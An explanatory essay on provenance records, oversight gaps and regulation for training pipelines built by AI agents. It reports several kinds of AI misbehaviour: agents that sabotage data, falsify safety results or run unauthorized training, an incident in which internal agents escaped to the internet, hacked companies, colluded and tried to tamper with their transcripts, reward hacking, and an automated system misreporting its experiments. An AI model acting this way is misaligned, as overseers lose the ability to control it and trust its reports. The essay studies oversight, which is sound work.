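# Provenance Records and Legibility Requirements for AI-Automated Training Pipelines

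## How AI agents build training pipelines, and what their developers still know

A training pipeline is the data, code, reward signals, settings and procedures that produce an AI model. People used to put nearly all of this together themselves, but at the companies that build the most capable models, AI agents (systems that plan work, write code and run experiments with little step-by-step direction) now do a large part of it. Some researchers therefore want developers to keep provenance records, which trace how a dataset, a piece of code or a finished model was made, in a form that people can use. How much these records would add depends on what the agents do and what the people in charge of them still know without records.

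### The parts of a pipeline

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very long list of numbers called weights, and training sets their values. In the deliberately simplified account in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge unstructured dataset, and then brings out the model's latent abilities with techniques such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

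Pretraining data is mostly text, and the model learns from it by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Somebody has to decide which sources to include, what to filter out and in what proportions to combine the rest. The resulting list of sources and proportions is the data mixture. Some of the text may be synthetic data, meaning that another model wrote it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe synthetic data as increasingly important to AI research.

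Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In fine-tuning, the model trains on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A simple program can score answers to a mathematics problem. When the task is to answer a vague question helpfully, developers often train a separate reward model to predict which of several answers a judge would prefer. The main model then learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, even where those scores are mistaken, so a small adjustment to the reward model can change the main model's behaviour in ways that nobody would find by reading the training examples.

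Training code carries all this out across thousands of chips. The settings include how much the weights change at each update and how long each stage lasts. Evaluations are the tests developers run on the result, and they determine which version of a recipe is kept.

Researchers improve a pipeline by running experiments. Chan and colleagues split this work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and making datasets), running them, and analysing the results. AI can take over some or all of these stages.

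### How much of this agents now do

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. These figures cover the whole codebase, with no separate figure for training code. The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code.

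Agents also run experiments. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. That task is narrow and has a fixed goal, but in a broader trial published the same month, Anthropic gave a team of agents the open AI safety question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97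 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

People still have their clearest edge in choosing what to try next, though the evidence there is thinner. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken what turned out to be a detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement, the numbers are more useful for tracking progress between models than for comparing models with people.

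In September 2026 Anthropic tried to summarize AI's role in its research and development with a single number, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads". Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent of the work stood at "collaborates" or above. None of the measured work had reached full autonomy. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

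People see very little of what those agents do in real time. According to Raj, an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect and blocks about one in 47,000. Another system reviews the activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human.

Bodkin and colleagues quote a definition under which Claude "leads" by "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs. They point out that the definition doesn't require the human to understand the work. Scripps News describes the human's role as mainly reviewing and approving. Someone who checks that a result looks right and approves it meets the definition just as well as someone who could rebuild the result from scratch. The 26 percent figure therefore measures who does the work, regardless of how well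 the supervisors understand it.

All these figures are also self-reported, and Claude did much of the measuring for the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then examined how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the automation level. Staff surveys are weak evidence too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. I trust the direction of these numbers, which all moved the same way within months, much more than the second digit of any of them.

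METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the first outside look in November. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The findings concern speed, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them at length. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, with significant uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less by contributing on its own. That fits the September index, in which much more work was at the "collaborates" level than at "leads".

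Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

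### Opaque weights and an opaque process

When people say that nobody understands how AI models work, they usually mean the weights. Training sets these billions of numbers through small automatic adjustments. No engineer picks any of them, and a person who reads through them cannot tell why the model gives one answer and not another. This was already true when people wrote every line of the training code, and perfect records would not change it.

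Not knowing how a model was made is different from not knowing how it works. There are definite answers to which texts it learned from, who decided to include them, what the reward model scored highly, and which version of the code ran, and someone could have recorded them at the time. Similarly, doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it steadies mood, while its manufacturers could account for every batch.

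The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If a new model starts to invent citations, developers who know the process can list what changed since the last version without the problem, remove the most likely cause and train again. They do not need to interpret the weights to do this. Developers who have lost track of the process have only the weights to examine, and they cannot interpret them. Bodkin and colleagues make the same distinction in their proposal for comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent examiner. They expect these people to have a deep understanding of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced the work, but to understand the root causes of the model's behaviour only as well as the industry in general does.

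The process can become opaque even if people are capable of understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of agents' work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before agents produce anything an expert could not follow.

### What developers could know without a record

No one ever read all the pretraining data of a large model either, but the research team knew who had made each choice, why, and what else the team had tried. The person who picked a data source could say what it was for, and the person who changed the reward model remembered the fault that prompted the change and probably earlier attempts that had made it worse. This knowledge was spread across many people. Bodkin and colleagues ask only that somebody responsible understands each key aspect, not that any one contributor can answer for everything.

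Developers used to pick up much of this knowledge incidentally, by helping one another. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* says work used to run on small favours, such as help with a script, each of which created "a little mutual awareness". The employee says Claude is faster, but each request to Claude is one that no longer goes to a colleague. Another employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, writes that his colleagues are less and less able, or willing, to take "true ownership" of work that models drive, and that he himself hardly looks at raw code any more. These remarks come from people who do the work, but they are individual accounts rather than measurements.

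Anthropic writes that in engineering, people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Its staff also correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, which the company interprets as a sign that the code works. That may well be right, but fewer interventions also give people fewer chances to learn how the work was done. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who withdraw from hands-on work could lose the "ground-level understanding" they need to spot errors.

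People who build pipelines themselves forget details, change employers and later give neater reasons for their decisions than they had at the time, and few could list every run they abandoned. Agents leave far more records. Chan and colleagues count this in favour of automation, because logs, intermediate outputs and chains of thought (the text a model writes while it works through a problem) could make an agent's work easier to audit than a person's. The knowledge may still exist, but someone has to search files for it when they could once have asked a colleague.

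### An invented example: the weekend run

Suppose a researcher asks a group of agents on a Friday evening to improve a post-training recipe and gives them a benchmark to aim at. Over the weekend, the agents run 400 experiments. They adopt a new data mixture that contains text from another model, adjust the reward model, and change 3,000 lines of code. By Monday morning, the benchmark score has risen by two points. The researcher reads the agents' one-page summary, finds it sensible, and approves the change.

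This would probably count as AI-led work on Epoch AI's scale. The researcher knows the goal, the score and whatever is on the page. Even if the page is accurate and names all three changes, the researcher may not know which model the new text came from, what problem the reward model adjustment was meant to fix, or which change produced the gain. If four colleagues had done the same work over several months, one of them could have answered each of these questions in conversation, at least roughly.

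The 399 losing experiments matter too. Suppose repeated runs of the same recipe, differing only in their random seeds, give scores with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The best of 400 such runs will on average score about three standard deviations, or 2.1 points, above the mean by luck alone. A two-point gain in a single planned comparison would be decent evidence that the new recipe is better, but the same gain from the best of 400 attempts could be noise unless the agents reran the winning recipe several times and the gain held up. A researcher whose one page covers only the winning run cannot tell which of these cases applies, even if every sentence on the page is true.

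## What the proposals require, and the argument behind them

In the weekend example, the researcher approves a change on Monday morning after seeing a score and one page of text. Lawmakers or managers who dislike this could make the company keep records of the 400 experiments, the new data and the changed code. They could make it report to a government how much of its research is done by agents and what goes wrong. Or they could require the researcher to understand the change before approving it. A company can do any one of these without the others. For example, it might keep complete records that nobody reads, or send a regulator accurate statistics about work that none of its staff could explain. The main proposals so far concern reporting and understanding, and mostly leave record-keeping implicit.

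### From human approval to human understanding

In 2024, an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a set of red lines. One, as quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, would forbid AI systems from copying or improving themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". The Monday approval arguably satisfies that wording, since a human explicitly gave it. Bodkin and colleagues object that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless.

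Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, noted that nobody had settled what makes human approval meaningful. They held a two-day workshop at which 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government reached general agreement on four recommendations. The first is that developers should "thoroughly understand the safety-critical details" of how they train and test their systems and assure themselves that the systems are safe, including the design of safety measures and the experiments that evaluate risk. Knowing facts about these details is not enough. In the weekend example, someone who can report that the agents adjusted the reward model knows a fact, while someone who can explain which fault the adjustment corrects, and what else it might alter, has some understanding.

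Clymer and colleagues make this recommendation because they fear sabotage by agents with goals of their own. Such agents might plant dangerous knowledge or goals in synthetic training data, falsify the results of safety experiments, or insert bugs into code. An AI system that judges other systems might also fail to report their harmful behaviour. Clymer and colleagues therefore say developers should inspect training data, check experimental code for signs of sabotage, and not let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them.

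The recommendation would be hard to follow without logs or provenance records, though it mentions neither. The same is true of the paper's second recommendation, that developers should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs. To recognize an unauthorized run, a developer needs a list of the authorized ones and a record of what the chips did.

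Clymer and colleagues want these practices in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. By their definition, a company has reached that point when giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic's published figures, such as Claude's share of merged code, don't measure this. They describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and say that most of the practices need more than two years of preparation.

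### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues describe more generally what automation might damage. They define oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and use that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs, and the oversight gap is the difference between this demand and the oversight people achieve. Oversight capacity is how much oversight people could achieve with the expertise, staff and tools they have. A company may fall well short of its capacity because oversight costs money or because someone is careless.

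Suppose, with some exaggeration, that each of the 400 weekend runs needs a 15-minute check. The researcher can do 32 checks in an eight-hour day, which leaves a gap of at least 368 unchecked runs. If better records cut each check to three minutes, capacity rises to 160 checks and the gap could shrink to 240. But if the researcher reads only the one-page summary, the gap stays at about 400 however good the records are. A requirement to keep records can raise capacity, but the company decides whether anyone uses it.

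Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues expect agents to produce more code, experiments and decisions that need review. Agents might also make more errors than people, including by reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. If progress speeds up, each decision could matter more, because the next model might be a larger jump. Companies may also employ fewer researchers to check the work, and the results may be harder to follow. However, more capable systems might make fewer errors than people, and AI could produce better oversight tools. Agents could also take over routine coding and give researchers more time for oversight, although researchers might spend that time making models more capable. Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which effects will be larger, so they propose 14 metrics to track.

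Several of these measures concern oversight directly. They cover how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, what agents have permission to do, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. The most laborious is a retrospective in which a company studies the defects it has found, how much human and automated review they went through, and how long they went unnoticed. A company would struggle to do this without records that link each defect to the change that caused it and to whoever reviewed that change. Bodkin and colleagues object that such figures arrive late and that there is no agreed level at which a company should stop.

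### Reports to governments and the public

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) turned some of these measures into suggestions for lawmakers. Its 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that policymakers should consider requiring AI companies to send standardized reports to governments and outside auditors.

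Many of the proposed reporting items concern speed, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and the division of spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Others concern oversight. Companies would report how they decide to give research agents a wider internal role, where agents influence high-stakes decisions, how people oversee them, and what incidents occur. The authors think stronger requirements make most sense for companies whose systems are at the frontier of research ability or pass some threshold of it, which they don't specify.

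From these reports, a government might learn that agents had made most of the decisions about training data at a company that year, but it would not learn which model wrote the text in a particular dataset. The reports give totals across many events, while a provenance record preserves each event. A company can publish an accurate total without keeping the details in a searchable form, but an auditor would need those details to check the total.

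The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made 23 recommendations on the same problem in 2026, but it did not recommend that companies keep provenance logs of what their research agents do. The closest recommendation is that companies voluntarily publish information, including what data they train on, how often people review or interrupt each kind of AI task, and how much computing goes to experiments that AI designed. The Institute advises against making this disclosure a legal duty. It does support legal duties covering risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave.

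Two other proposals in the same report come close to record keeping. One is for CAISI, the US government's AI centre, to write guidelines on how much human oversight automated research requires and how companies should monitor agents. The other is to invest in verification technology, which would let a rival company or state check what a data centre is doing. One such method reruns a small sample of the computations to see whether they match what the operator claimed, so it needs an existing record to check against.

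### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, to document how their models were developed. The rules for these models took effect in August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation that covers the items listed in Annex XI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include the training process, its methods, and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made".

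Annex XI also covers the "type and provenance of data" used for training, testing and validation. The same phrase appears in Annex XII, which governs what providers must tell companies that build products on their models (European Union, 2024). European law therefore already requires data provenance and design rationale (the reasons for a choice), two of the things that advocates of records want. But a full design rationale would also name the alternatives and explain why the developers rejected them, and Annex XI does not mention alternatives or failed experiments.

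The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives some idea of how much detail would satisfy a regulator, because it includes a form for providers to fill in. In the transcription by Dastra, a compliance software company, the recommended length for the description of the training process is 400 words. The sample answer covers a model's entire training in three sentences: random starting weights, one pass over a large body of text, then ten passes over a dataset of human preferences. A separate entry covers how and why the provider made its key design choices. A company could fill in this form truthfully and never mention the weekend run. The form would still help a regulator learn roughly what kind of training took place, but nobody could use it to trace a fault to one of 3,000 changed lines.

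Providers who sign the code agree to keep the documentation for ten years, protect its integrity, and show it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, according to Digital Policy Alert. Qualifying open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

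These duties apply to models on the European market, so they cover the work of internal agents only indirectly. When agents help to train a model that the company later sells in Europe, the company must document that model's training whether people or agents did the work, but it need not say which of them made a given choice. An agent that never leaves the company may itself fall outside these duties. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*, excludes models that companies use for research and development before putting them on the market. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a further exception for a provider's own model used in purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.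 Lawyers could argue about whether writing the training code for a commercial model is "essential" to that product.

European rules are stricter in some other cases. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the code treats risk assessment as work for a model's whole lifecycle, but it is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. Under Annex IV of the Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to document the rationale for their design choices and their decisions about trade-offs between technical solutions. That is closer to what an investigator of the weekend run would want, but the requirement applies to the hiring tool, not to the agents that trained the model inside it.

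### American law and the example of banks

American law requires less documentation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish a risk management framework that also covers models used internally. The Institute for Progress notes that neither law requires disclosure specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 incident in which its internal agents reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

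Bills before Congress would go further on reporting. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to periodically send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports about internal models that show, unprompted, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. As the Institute for Progress describes them, the bills would require reports to the government about risks and events, but would not require anyone to preserve the history of a dataset or an experiment. Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that existing mandatory frameworks, including the European code, either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify what companies must measure.

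Banking offers a more developed precedent. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the models banks use for tasks such as estimating loan losses. They asked banks to document each model in enough detail that someone unfamiliar with it could understand how it works, what it assumes and where its limits are. According to Bodkin and colleagues, mature practice in this field also includes logging material problems that arise while a model is in use and working consistently to fix them. The American guidance based its standard on what a reader could understand, which makes failure easier to detect than the European form's list of topics and suggested lengths does. A supervisor can give the file to a competent person who doesn't know the model and see what they can't work out.

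When American regulators revised the guidance in 2026, however, they excluded generative and agentic AI, calling it "novel and rapidly evolving". Bodkin and colleagues point out that even the most mature discipline of model risk management therefore excludes these systems. The exclusion is only weak evidence that good records of agents' work are impossible, since the regulators cited novelty and their guidance concerns banks rather than AI developers. But anyone who copies the current bank rules can't assume that regulators have already worked out how to apply them to agents.

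### The strongest case for records

One argument for keeping records is that agents leave far fuller traces of their work than people do. Chan and colleagues list logs, chains of thought, and activations, which are the internal numbers a model computes as it works. They also note that a company can watch agents continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. This advantage lasts only if someone keeps and organizes the traces.

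Provenance is easiest to record when the data is created, which strengthens the case for requiring records. While an agent is generating synthetic text, its infrastructure can attach the model's name and version to each file with almost no extra work. A year later, after other programs have filtered and mixed the files, nobody may be able to recover that information. Keeping the records also lets a company decide later who should read them.

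Suppose model A wrote training text for models B and C but not for D, and engineers later discover that A had been inserting subtly false answers. Data lineage, the part of a provenance record that traces data to its sources, transformations and generating models, would show them that B and C were trained on A's text and D was not. Without it, they would have to suspect all three, or hope that tests could identify the affected models. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws from the research process may be undetectable in the finished model, and that removing them requires expensive retraining. By ruling out D, the record could spare the engineers an entire training run.

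Records also support the other demands. An auditor needs them to check a company's reports, and a researcher who wants to understand a change needs something to study besides the agents' summary. People who doubt that anyone will read most of the files can still want them for investigations. The July incident partly supports this view. Investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents, working on tasks meant to be separate, had coordinated over a makeshift message board. However, Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

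### The argument in six premises

This argument supports a legal or voluntary requirement only if several claims are true. People who reject the requirement often accept some of them, so it helps to state each one separately.

1. *Facts about the process bear on safety even when the weights are opaque.* The claim is that knowing which data, code and reward signals produced a model helps people to predict, find or repair its faults, although they cannot read the weights. One ground for doubt comes from Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote. They describe a model's behaviour as an emergent property that its designers did not intentionally write into the program. If small causes in training have effects that nobody can foresee, an exact list of ingredients may reveal little about danger, and developers might do better to test the finished model. Most conditions that companies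 and researchers have proposed for pausing or adding safeguards do concern the model itself, for instance its score on tests of dangerous abilities.

2. *Records can capture those facts.* This requires completeness, meaning that a record includes everything that mattered to the result. Infrastructure can automatically save which version of the code ran, in what is called a captured record. It is less clear that anything can save the reason for a choice, or a change that emerges gradually. Casserini and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, argue that agents can cause a slow drift across a whole system that reviewers miss when they compare one version of the code with the next. Clymer and colleagues describe a more hostile case, in which agents compromise a server so that developers don't know what code is running on it. A log of the authorized runs would then be accurate and would omit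 the one that mattered.

3. *The records are true.* A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was made. When an agent composes its own summary or explanation, which is a written account, the account also needs faithfulness: the reason it gives must be the one that actually produced the choice. Clymer and colleagues consider it possible that agents will falsify safety results, and Chan, Winter and colleagues say that current systems sometimes misrepresent their work. A false record can be worse than none, because a reviewer who trusts it may stop looking.

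4. *People can read the records, and do.* Legibility is the property that a given reader can answer a given question from a record in the time available. It depends heavily on the reader. An investigator may have weeks and one specific question, while the researcher on Monday has perhaps an hour and must decide whether anything at all is wrong. Bodkin and colleagues doubt that people are keeping up. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the output of code had risen while human review comments per line had fallen, with far lower rates for code from automated accounts. They also cite an OpenAI researcher, known as roon, who says that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago and now have to ask another copy of the model to read it.

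5. *Reading gives understanding.* Understanding, in the sense that matters here, is the ability to explain a process, predict what a change to it would do, and correct it when it fails. Someone might find every entry in a log, answer factual questions about it, and still be unable to do this. Clymer and colleagues imply as much when they ask developers to go beyond knowing the facts. Bodkin and colleagues doubt the premise strongly enough to propose comprehension audits, which test the people instead of the documents. They observe that none of the research metrics published by Anthropic and OpenAI addresses what staff understand. A defender of records can reply that understanding has to start from some information, even if the information isn't enough by itself.

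6. *The benefit is worth the cost.* The cost includes storage and engineering, but also researchers' time and the risk that rivals obtain valuable methods. Chan and colleagues accept that oversight can slow research, and that different people will weigh this differently. The benefit depends partly on how dangerous automated research turns out to be. Participants in a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely highly automated AI research is, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre. Some observers expect people to lose much of their ability to understand and control AI, while others regard AI in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". Someone who holds the second view could accept every other premise and still think that ordinary software records are enough. The Institute for Progress deals with this disagreement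 by favouring measures that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely. Record keeping might pass that test if companies mostly saved what their systems already produce, and would have more trouble passing it if researchers had to write and check explanations for thousands of experiments a week.

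## Provenance: recording data, code and experiments

The researcher who approves a training run may not know which model wrote its training text. With a provenance record, they could find out in a few minutes, but only if it contains the right facts and links them together. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such records in 2013, and recent proposals for AI agents build on it.

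### Entities, activities and agents

According to W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a provenance record describes the people, institutions, things and processes that helped to produce, influence or deliver data or another object. The model has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An edited file counts as a new entity, so "the reward model" in the weekend example is at least two entities, one before the agents' adjustment and one after. An *activity*, such as a training run or running a script to filter a dataset, takes place over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, the existence of an entity, or what another agent does. Agents can be people, organizations or running software, so the researcher, the company and each AI agent all qualify.

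The rest of the model consists mainly of relations. An activity can use an entity or generate one. An agent can act on behalf of another, which W3C calls delegation, and the agent that delegates keeps some of the responsibility. A record may also include a plan, which lists the steps an agent intended to take and may differ from the steps it took.

Derivation, where one entity influenced another, is harder to establish. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never applies it. The painter's work used that paint and generated a picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. Derivation requires both use and generation, but these aren't sufficient, and W3C doesn't specify how to establish real influence. The same problem arises in training. If a program reads a folder of 50 files and its filter discards one, an automatic record of file access will still list all 50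 as inputs. An investigator relying on that record would have one unnecessary file to check, which is much better than having an input missing from the record.

An agent can also be an entity in this provenance model, so a company can record where an AI agent came from, including which model it runs on and how the company trained that model.

### The weekend run as a graph

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) describes a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She follows the record from the chart to the step that drew it, then to the step that grouped the figures by region, and then to that step's inputs, a government dataset and a list of regions. She also finds the names of the man who did both steps and the company he worked for. All the arrows between entities, such as the chart, and activities, such as drawing it, point from later to earlier.

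In a graph of the weekend, the new model would be at one end. The winning training run generated it, and that run used the new data mixture, the adjusted reward model, one version of the code and a settings file, each with its own history. An AI agent was responsible for the run, with the Friday instructions as its plan. The agent acted on behalf of the researcher, who acted on behalf of the company.

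Suppose the researcher wants to know where batch 17 of the new text came from. The search goes backwards:

1. The new model came from the winning run.
2. That run used version 2 of the data mixture.
3. A mixing script generated version 2 from 60 batches of text, including batch 17.
4. A filtering script generated batch 17 from a raw file.
5. A generation job wrote the raw file on Sunday at 2:14 in the morning, using a named model at a particular version and a file of prompts.

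The researcher now knows which model wrote the text, without reading any of it. But if the mixing script had recorded only which folder it read, the search would have ended at the third step with 60 candidates. The graph also doesn't show why the agent picked that model, which belongs in the design rationale.

Someone who only traces back from the new model might never find the 399 losing runs, because none of them contributed data or code to it. But those runs affected which recipe won. To include them, the record has to list the choice of a winner as a separate activity that used all 400 scores.

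### Logs, lineage, version histories and reruns

Software teams already keep several types of record that could pass for provenance, and they answer different questions.

| Record | What it contains | What the researcher could learn | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Prompts, tool calls and file changes, in order of time | What the agent had in front of it when it changed the reward model | Which of the events affected the new model |
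| Lineage graph | Links from each item back to its inputs | Which model wrote batch 17 | Whether batch 17 raised the score |
| Version history | Successive versions of each file | Which of the 3,000 lines changed on Sunday | Which runs used the changed lines |
| Replayable run | The code, data, settings and software needed to run it again | Whether the gain appears again, with or without batch 17 | Why the agent tried this recipe |

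TRACE, the auditing framework that *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) introduces, logs the complete context an agent receives before each call to the model, every tool call, and every change to the agent's memory and working files. The agent cannot see the extension that does the logging. Anyone tracing batch 17 through such a log would probably find everything they needed, but they would have to pick out the relevant events and connect them themselves. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) give the example of an automated paper-writing run with more than 800 events. The log records every event, but it doesn't identify any of the paper's claims or connect them to measurements.

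There is some evidence that ready-made links help. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents a research system that saves checkpoints and provenance as it works. Its developers had the same AI auditors check 50 claims from that system and 50 from each of two others against the respective records. The auditors did worse on the other two systems, where the evidence was recorded but spread across separate experiments. The developers were testing their own system, and the claims differed between systems, so I would not put much weight on the size of the gap.

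A version history, by contrast, doesn't show which results an edit has made out of date. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) describes an agent that edits the script for step 2 of an analysis without alerting the researcher. A result in step 8 depends on that script and is now out of date. The edit appears in the version history, but to discover that the result is stale, someone also needs to know when each file appeared and have a link from step 8 back to the script.

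Collecting such links without relying on the agent to report them takes some engineering. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant, builds its record by monitoring the agent's files. When the agent opens a file with a reading or editing tool, the tool call includes the file's name, so the link is easy to record. When the agent runs a script, the command doesn't show which files the script uses, so the assistant compares the working folder before and after. This comparison reveals what the script wrote, but not what it read and left unchanged. For training data, the files a script read are often the ones that matter. Older tools avoid this gap by tracing every file that a program opens.

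To establish which of the agents' three changes produced the two-point gain, a company has to do new runs that each leave one change out, because no log or graph can show this. If it wants the answer later, it has to save enough to make those runs possible.

### What recent research systems record

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let a coding agent choose its own research questions and reported on five consecutive runs. The agent kept append-only records, meaning it could add entries but was not supposed to remove any. It had to save its plans before running the experiments that used them. It also saved a timeline and every call to an outside model, including the reply and the cost. It listed its claims with the evidence for each and marked which claims were exploratory. A single command regenerates all the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling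 any AI model.

A reviewing agent, built on another company's model, ran that command on all five first drafts and reproduced the numbers each time. In the last run, the records also exposed an unsupported claim, even though the numbers were correct. The research agent had planned a control in which it scrambled the satellite data it was testing, and the scrambled data changed the result about as much as the real data did. Before seeing any results, the research agent had written a rule for qualifying its conclusion in such a case, but its draft abstract ignored the rule. The reviewer caught this, which the abstract alone would not have revealed, and the research agent withdrew its claim that the satellite data had helped.

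The records also had faults. In three runs, after software automatically condensed the agent's conversation, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura therefore took all times from the separate records of a supervising agent. Fujimura also points out that the reviewer reran the agent's own code, so the check could have missed an error in the code's design.

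Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory propose a common format for records of this kind. Each draft, dataset, code version or claim gets a permanent identifier. Each step that turns one into another gets an entry with its inputs and outputs, and each test result is attached to the specific item tested. The format translates fairly directly into W3C's model, with items as entities and steps as activities, but it adds links between claims and evidence. In one of their examples, a draft has a score of 87.4, but the score recorded in the experiment was 84.7. A checking program follows the link from the sentence to the table and records a failure. A reviewer can then search for all failed claims without reading the whole log.

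Those extra links are needed because an item can derive from something that doesn't support it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of W3C-style records, which capture what ran but not why a research claim is correct. In one case it describes, an automated system called The AI Scientist planned to test several settings, changed its code while debugging so that it tested only one, and then wrote up the results as if it had tested them all. A lineage graph could record every one of these steps accurately.

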